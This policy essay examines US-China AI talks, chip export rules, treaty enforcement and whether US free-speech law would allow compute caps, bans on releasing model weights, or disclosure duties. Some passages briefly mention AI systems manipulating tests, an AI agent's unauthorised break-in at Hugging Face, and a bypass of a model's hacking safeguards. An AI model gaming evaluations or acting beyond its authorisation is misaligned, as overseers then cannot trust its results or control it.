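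Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI". The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. A column in India's Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In mid-November, VOA (2026) reported that the AI channel was not yet operating and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

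Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems.

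TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

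| Subject | Who has confirmed it | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Nothing |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent, in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting | Nothing |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent, in an interview | How armies use AI, but not its development |
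| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference | Unknown |

### What they have refused

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he said that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). These statements are compatible with shared safety tests and other low-cost rules, but not with a halt, which would cost the AI industry a great deal.

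Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that officials were discussing guardrails even as Trump rejected them in public. Trump's later announcement suggests that his public position can change, but it is unclear how far.

China's position is less clear. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards in September with Trump's resistance to them. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) adds that Xi proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI. But a call for human control is not an offer to slow down, and the Tribune column describes Beijing as "conceding nothing on capability". The state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's slowdown, but this is weaker evidence than a government's answer to a formal offer, and Washington has made no such offer.

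Other governments have asked for more. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. The Tribune lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. They want companies to publish safety protocols, and they call for mandatory testing and outside review. They also want governments to report serious incidents to one another, and they ask the UN to consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passes a capability threshold.

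That goes well beyond the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, but it is not a call for a halt or a compute cap. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, Japan, India or South Korea.

Scientists from the two countries have found more common ground. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule would restrict development, unlike anything the two governments have put in writing. However, the researchers could not commit their governments to it.

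The American public also seems more willing to accept limits than its government is. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. People who want to wait for proof of safety may still oppose a treaty that China could break. Finke finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data from most other countries is scarce.

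### Which game each government thinks it is in

Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would accept, because a country that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to sound worried. They do give some idea of how leaders see the stakes.

Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". Bessent said the United States must stay ahead and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. If winning alone is the best outcome, the two countries face the prisoner's dilemma. But Trump has also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". A president who really believed that the winner could lose control of it would face something closer to the trust dilemma.

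Xi's language fits the trust dilemma better. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control. But China is building its own chips, and its companies keep releasing stronger models. This fits either game, because a government in a trust dilemma will still race if it doubts that its rival is holding back.

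The two governments could also have different incentives. If the United States thinks it would gain from cheating and China does not, the agreement depends most on China's ability to check on the United States. American debate about verification is mostly about how the United States would check on China.

Whether the two countries would join and stay may also depend on which danger an agreement addresses. Neither government gains if terrorists use AI to make a virus, so both can oppose it without giving up anything they want. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting talks to shared problems of this kind, including cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and favors a modest technical exchange over an arms-control deal. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends regular meetings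 with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' talks about encounters between their military ships and aircraft. Those military talks have survived many quarrels, and their working group met again in Shanghai in November.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former Israeli financial regulator, proposes linking talks on risk to limits on development. The two governments would agree now on warning signs and on what they will do when one appears. The signs could include AI doing more AI research by itself, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If a sign appeared, certain kinds of development would slow or pause until safeguards caught up.

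A promise to pause if warning signs appear is easier to make than a promise to pause immediately, because neither country gives anything up when it signs. But someone would have to check each country's laboratories for those signs, and the leading country would probably reach them first. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, and only the country that triggers a warning has to pause, American companies would stop while Chinese ones caught up. American negotiators would probably insist that a warning in either country require both to pause. Chinese negotiators could object that their companies were being stopped because of what an American model had done.

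### How chips change the bargain

Amodei would limit any American slowdown to the size of the lead over China. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead is enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China persists because people point to whichever Chinese strength looks most alarming, such as its electricity or engineers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

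If Qian is right, a wider lead will not by itself persuade Washington to slow down, because a government that never says how large a lead is enough can always ask for a larger one.

The United States tightened its chip controls on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to an estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

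At 40 percent efficiency, 750 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in about 39 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025. The rule therefore obstructs frontier training, but a Chinese company could stay below its threshold and still carry out a training run that MIRI's draft would ban.

The rule also creates records that a treaty could use. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns them. The requirement can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving a restricted customer. A chip register would need some of this information. But the United States would mainly learn about companies from China and other restricted countries,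 so Beijing would want equivalent information about American companies.

The rule makes a treaty harder in another respect. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed an earlier control on the export of model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. If a treaty restricted the spread of weights, Washington would have to bring back a similar control.

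The new controls may not survive in their present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not. The administration is divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued it, has favoured selling American chips to China.

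Chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China. Washington might allow more chip sales to declared data centres in return for inspections there. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn how China used it. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls from the talks, which makes modest talks easier but prevents such a trade.

The offer may lose value over time. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best NVIDIA chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If the companies become self-sufficient, the United States will have less to offer, and inspectors will have to track Chinese-made chips,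 which the sales records of NVIDIA and TSMC don't cover.

Whether the United States and China would join and stay depends partly on the form of the limit. A freeze on each country's total computing power would preserve the American advantage, and China might accept it only until it felt strong enough to leave, as Japan did with the interwar naval treaties. An equal cap on every training run would remove much of that advantage, so the United States would give up more.

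### Punishing a violation

Finke describes two ways to enforce an agreement. In the familiar one, states respond to a violation with sanctions or take it to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so the council could punish other countries but not them. Sanctions need no UN vote, but the two countries trade so much with each other that either would hurt itself by sanctioning the other.

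Denying chips to a violator would work best against countries other than the United States and China. The United States could not punish its own violation this way, and China could fall back on its own chips, though they are worse. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did in 2025. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. VOA reports that a Chinese spokeswoman, asked about the declaration, objected to closed, exclusive groupings. The group could become the basis for denying chips to violators, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, did not sign.

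Finke's other possibility is for the parties to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. A party that discovered a violation could withhold its key and stop the violator's chips without using force. This would be fast, but the secure hardware does not exist at the necessary scale. Each government would also be giving its main rival the ability to turn off part of its economy.

States can threaten sabotage without a treaty. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. Such a threat might keep an agreement in force if inspections failed, but it could also start a war over a mistake.

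The governments most afraid of superintelligence would attack on the weakest evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose a government believes that war would be half as bad as a rival's superintelligence, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. It should then attack once it is more than 50 percent sure the project exists. If it believes war would be only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. At that level of confidence, nine out of ten attacks would hit a country that had no such project.

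Good verification and a working incident channel would both make such mistakes less likely. Without the channel, a country whose data centre suddenly failed might suspect sabotage. But neither measure would make it safe to attack a nuclear power that really was cheating.

Finke assumes that the parties would be unable to shut down one another's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That would give them little reason to trust one another. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Paris climate agreement twice. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

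### When the limits would end

Countries may be more willing to join if they know how the limits could end. Finke distinguishes the condition for raising a compute cap from the condition for ending the agreement, and assumes governments would raise the cap in steps. A good condition should track the real danger, and the parties should be able to tell when it has been met. It should also leave governments enough freedom that they don't feel driven to cheat.

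A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger, and companies could get ready to build before it arrived. A period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence that ending the limits was safe, since the models in use during that period would be weaker than the ones the agreement had prevented. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

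Progress in safety would track the danger best, but it is hard to measure. Finke discusses a test in which paid experts spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the test was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a government that had raised the cap after the first result would have acted too soon.

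Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits and the governments would decide whether to accept them. If the governments could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This plan is weak because the agreement expires unless the parties renew it. A government that wanted to resume racing would only have to refuse the conditions and the extension. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until the danger has passed, so a government that wanted to keep the halt could refuse to lift it. The United States might prefer Finke's rule because it could leave with its companies still ahead, but that possibility could deter China from joining.

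If algorithms improve threefold each year, a fixed cap would in effect rise about 240-fold over those five years. Finke accepts that such a cap would not pause AI development.

Finke thinks individual countries would also need a right to withdraw as long as a country outside the agreement might build frontier AI. Without that threat, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Even without the clause, international treaty law would let a country leave if all the others consented, and sometimes after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as such a change.

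### What would show that a government had moved

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying the United States wants "strategic stability" with China. The article also reports slow progress on a memorandum to prevent military accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it. Limits on AI would be far more contentious than this memorandum.

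If the United States and China agreed on a written definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, they would show that they were serious about managing risk, but not that either would accept limits. Advance notice of training runs above a stated size would be stronger evidence, because each government would be telling its rival about its most valuable projects.

The clearest sign that the United States was willing to join would be an offer to relax chip controls in exchange for inspections that also applied to American data centres. Trump could also sign a law that slowed American companies without waiting for China. China could show willingness by declaring its largest data centres, including military ones, or by letting foreign evaluators into a company such as DeepSeek. Either government could also delay a frontier training run and let the other verify the delay, which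 a country determined to win the race would not want to do.

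## Free speech: limits on training and on releasing models

If the United States agreed to restrict AI, Congress would have to write the limits into law, and AI companies could challenge that law in court. Their broadest argument would probably be that the law violated the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether training a model, publishing its weights or supplying its answers counts as speech, so lawyers on both sides argue mostly by analogy to lower-court rulings on other kinds of software.

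### The levels of scrutiny

A court would first ask whether the law restricts speech. If the law regulates only conduct, such as a factory's emissions, the government needs little more than a rational reason for it and nearly always wins.

If the law does restrict speech, the court asks whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message, as a ban on political posters would. It must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. This test requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message, as a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. does. It has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which many laws survive, so it must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than needed.

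Even a law that mentions no subject is content-based if the government adopted it because it dislikes what people are saying.

People can also express themselves through conduct. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). It reasoned that the government used the cards to run the draft, a purpose unrelated to his message, and that the ban restricted expression no more than that purpose required. In 1989 the Court sided with a man who had burned an American flag, because Texas punished flag-burning for the message it sent.

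A state can, for example, ban outdoor fires during a dry year, even though protesters then cannot burn effigies (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*).

### When code is speech

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish the program or his paper about it. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly did not rule on object code,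 the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

*Bernstein* is the most famous of the code cases, but the 1999 opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the slogan "code is speech" goes far beyond the opinion. On his reading, the majority held only that speech does not lose its protection merely because it is written in code.

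Two later decisions are still good law. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges must also consider what the code does when it runs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

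Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from these and similar cases that courts often uphold limits on software because the government has a good reason to regulate its function. Aaron Scher is the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the cases do support it. A company that persuaded a judge that its model was speech could therefore still lose its case.

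### The TikTok decision

The most useful recent precedent on national security is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2025. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, where 170 million people used it. The government argued that China could collect Americans' personal data through the app and secretly change what they saw.

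The justices upheld the law unanimously. They assumed, without deciding, that it restricted speech, and treated it as content-neutral because the concern about data had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. Under intermediate scrutiny, they deferred heavily to Congress's prediction of how China might use the data. They also rejected TikTok's argument that Congress should have chosen a milder remedy. They thought the company's size and Chinese ownership justified singling it out.

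A lawyer defending a compute cap would cite nearly all of this. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and a cap would restrict American companies that no foreign adversary controls. China's interest in collecting data was also well documented, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Supporters of a cap may find the earlier decision by the appeals court in Washington more reassuring, because that court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

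### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose Congress made it a crime to train an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and a company sued.

The government would argue that training is an industrial process in which chips multiply numbers for weeks and no one communicates with anyone. It would add that the limit applies equally to language models and weather models. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that people were using for prostitution. The Court applied no First Amendment test because the state was not regulating the sale of books. A general limit on computing would fit that precedent well.

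The company would reply that the right to speak includes the right to produce speech. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. A compute cap would likewise fall on a few large developers, who need computing power to produce a model that writes. The company would also cite *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), in which Michel Paradis, a lawyer who lectures at Columbia, argues that developers exercise editorial judgement when they choose the text a model learns from. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it.

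The editorial argument is stronger against a rule about training data than against a compute cap. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could still train on any text it chose, but its model would be less capable. Congress could also justify singling out large training runs on the ground that only they might produce a dangerous model, whereas Minnesota had no good reason to single out newspapers. A court would more likely treat training as conduct, or as conduct with some expression in it, than as pure speech.

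If the court found some expression in training, it would then ask whether the cap was aimed at content. The cap limits the number of arithmetic steps, whatever the subject matter, so it is neutral on its face. Exceptions could undermine that neutrality. MIRI's draft would allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and a company could complain that Congress was favouring medical models over models that discuss politics. The government would answer that a medical model is exempt because it can do less, regardless of the content it produces. Drafters could avoid the argument by basing exceptions on measured ability or by having none.

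Congress's stated reasons would also matter. If members said they feared that AI would spread propaganda, a judge might treat the cap as an attempt to restrict content. The government would be in a safer legal position, as it was in the TikTok case, if members instead cited the risk of losing control of AI agents that act on their own.

Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest if the danger is real. Mark and Scher note that in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They expect courts to be more receptive to the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons than to loss of control, which may seem too abstract. They wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructiveness. The break-in at Hugging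 Face in July 2026 gives the government better evidence that AI agents can take serious unauthorised actions, although hacking a website is far less serious than causing human extinction.

The level of scrutiny determines how much of this evidence the government needs. Judges would probably defer to a careful congressional prediction under intermediate scrutiny, as they did with TikTok, but they might not under strict scrutiny. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state could not prove that the games caused harm.

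The burden on speech would be modest in one sense, since people could keep using existing models and say anything they liked with or without them. But the cap is so low that dozens of models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. The company could point out that none of them had caused a catastrophe, and propose safety tests or a cap of 10^26 instead.

The government would answer that tests come too late if training itself is dangerous, and that a cap has to leave a margin for better algorithms. These arguments would probably satisfy intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive rule. Under strict scrutiny, the judge would have to decide whether less restrictive measures could work, and AI researchers disagree about much the same question.

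A simple cap would therefore probably survive, but the rest of MIRI's scheme is more vulnerable. A developer would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If training counts as speech, this is a licensing system, and judges distrust officials who can refuse permission to speak. Mark and Scher list the usual safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. Courts require less of a content-neutral system, but an American judge could not order a Chinese inspector to justify a refusal.

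### The right to compute

Some opponents of AI regulation want legislatures to recognise a "right to compute". They argue that people now need computers to speak, learn and run a business, so limits on owning or using them burden both free speech and property. Montana enacted the first such statute in April 2025, and legislators elsewhere have proposed others. Montana's law requires government limits on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and challengers don't have to show that the computing is speech.

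Montana's statute binds the state and its local governments. It would make a Montana compute cap harder to pass, but it could not block a federal cap, because valid federal law overrides state law. The statute also protects computing only for "lawful purposes", and a training run that broke a federal cap would not be lawful. Montana could refuse to let its officials help enforce the cap, but that would matter little as long as large runs take place in a few data centres that federal inspectors can visit.

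No federal court has recognised a general constitutional right to compute. A plaintiff would have to argue for one from cases such as *Minneapolis Star*, which protect people from rules that single out speakers, but not from every rule that makes their equipment scarcer. The argument for such a right would become much more persuasive if better algorithms led governments to lower the cap until it covered ordinary computers.

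### Are weights speech?

A ban on publishing weights looks more like a restriction on speech than a compute cap does, because it stops people from giving information to the public. Rozenshtein argues that weights are instructions to a machine. People can learn how a short program works by reading it, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at billions of weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this does not make padlocks speech.

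Salib and colleagues add that no human writes the weights either. They rely on a Supreme Court test under which conduct counts as expression if the person intends to convey a particular message and an audience would probably understand it. Mark and Scher agree about weights, but think the First Amendment likely protects the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another.

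Paradis would give weights more protection than algorithms. He sees an algorithm as a set of instructions, and courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions for tax evasion or drug-making. He sees weights as data that encode a large body of human speech, and compares them to the pits on a CD, which people can't read either, although the music they encode is protected. He also argues that weights carry a point of view their creators chose, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

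Paradis is right that speech need not be readable in its raw form or convey a clear message. The Supreme Court has said that abstract paintings and nonsense poems are protected. But a CD player reproduces the recording the musician made, while a model produces answers nobody has written, including answers its developers would reject. His example fits a small model trained to promote an ideology better than it fits a frontier model that will argue either side of any question on request.

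Even if weights are not speech, a ban on releasing them could affect the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein concedes this, and compares it to a ban on selling a video game, which would be unconstitutional even though nobody reads the game's object code. But he argues that hundreds of millions of people already use closed models through the cloud and don't need the weights. This argument works only if companies can still offer the same model through their own servers, which a treaty might also prevent. It also doesn't apply to people who want a model that a company cannot monitor or withdraw, or to scientists who need the weights to study how models work.

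California's SB 1047 nearly produced a test case. The bill would have required developers of very large models either to show that their models could not reasonably help cause mass casualties or to take precautions that would have made open release difficult. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Salib and colleagues thought the bill would have survived intermediate scrutiny, even if no developer could make its model safe enough to release. But they thought a state could not deliberately set standards so high that nobody would ever meet them.

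An indefinite ban on powerful open models might look like such a standard. The government could argue in defense that researchers do not yet know how to make the models safe, and its case would be stronger if the law specified what evidence would end the ban.

### Outputs and their audience

An AI model has no constitutional rights, but the people who make and use it do. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment should protect what models produce, because developers shape the outputs and users both create speech with the model and receive information from it. The paper argues that the users' rights are probably more important. An audience can have rights even when the speaker has none. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court held that Americans have a right to receive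 communist propaganda from abroad by mail.

Salib and colleagues answer that a general model is designed to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither its maker nor its user knows or believes. Their example is an accurate description of how the western corn rootworm mates, which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about. They would treat a model as a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than speech. They still think a law forbidding AI systems from criticising the government would be unconstitutional.

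Mark and Scher take the middle position that text a person makes with a model is that person's speech. This seems the most natural view when someone uses AI to draft a letter to a newspaper, but it is less convincing when an agent works alone for a week and sends messages its user never sees.

| | Training algorithms | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salib and colleagues** | Sometimes protected | Almost never expression | Generally not expression, though users have some rights |
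| **Mark and Scher** | Probably protected | Probably not protected | Protected as the user's speech |
| **Paradis** | Usually intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Left open |
| **Volokh, Lemley and Henderson** | Not their subject | Not their subject | Protected through users and developers |

Courts have said little so far about whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to it, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Her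 ruling concerned whether the lawsuit could proceed and does not bind other judges.

The status of outputs matters most for limits based on what a model can do. To enforce Amodei's proposed thresholds, a regulator might test whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, and would block it because of the text it produced. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call such a test content-based and apply strict scrutiny, though they think a narrow rule about weapons of mass destruction could still survive. A FLOP limit tracks danger less well but is easier to defend in court, because nobody has to examine the model's answers.

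### What developers must disclose

A treaty would also require companies to report on their work, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets a form of intermediate scrutiny named *Central Hudson*, after a 1980 case. The most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, lets the government require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

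The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, which requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of his decision. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help customers choose between models, and he saw nothing in its text aimed at influencing the output of xAI's models. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that xAI claimed the law would expose its trade secrets, but had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'.

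California's victory was provisional. Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test, not the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might still win later. xAI appealed, and at the hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed doubtful of its case. They mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not ruled by early December.

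A climate decision from the same court that month may show which disclosures a state can require. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, California can make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now it cannot make them report indirect emissions or the financial risks of climate change. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgements on contested questions.

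A duty to report the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building would fit that advice. A duty to publish an assessment of whether a model might escape human control would be riskier, because the company would have to give an opinion on a disputed subject. Drafters could reduce the risk by having companies send these assessments confidentially to a regulator, or by having the regulator write its own.

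### The June 2026 export restriction

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

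Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and is a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It employs developers in Canada who had lost access. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). News reports of the lawsuit mention no free-speech claim. Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. The government lifted the restriction after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

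In a separate case, Anthropic sued the government on free-speech grounds after the government put it on a supply-chain blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Lawfare reports that Anthropic accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety. A company can make that claim whether or not its models are speech, so the case probably won't settle much about whether a compute cap would violate free-speech law.

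The American customers who lost the models could have challenged the June order on speech grounds. So could foreigners living in the United States, but not foreigners abroad, who have no First Amendment rights. The challengers would have had to persuade a judge that using a model involves speaking or receiving speech. The government would have answered that it was worried about hacking, not about what users wanted to say. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that export rules already exempt software that is widely available to the public, which reflects First Amendment values. A ban on publishing weights would probably have to narrow that exemption.

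Legion had good reason to rely on the wording of the export statutes, because judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions when a statute can settle the case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority for the order plausible. Mark and Scher expect that permanent limits would need a new act of Congress, since courts no longer let agencies claim major powers under old, general laws. If Congress passed a clear statute to carry out a treaty, companies could no longer use Legion's argument and would have to rely more on the Constitution.

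### Which limits are most exposed

The table ranks the five kinds of limit from the least to the most likely to fail on free-speech grounds.

| Limit | How a court would probably treat it | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls on chips** | As a rule about goods | A limit so low that it covers ordinary computers |
| **Compute cap** | As conduct, or under intermediate scrutiny | Exceptions based on a model's subject, and permits without safeguards |
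| **Checks between steps** | Intermediate scrutiny for most parts | Tests of what a model says, and compulsory opinions about risk |
| **Ban on releasing weights** | Intermediate scrutiny, with a real chance of strict | No other way for the public to use the model |
| **Ban on research** | Strict scrutiny or harder | It forbids people to teach and publish ideas |

The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable. A regulator's power to block any model on vague grounds might be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a clear ban on releasing weights. The last row's place is the most certain, because courts have long treated scientific papers as speech and are very reluctant to let the government stop their publication.

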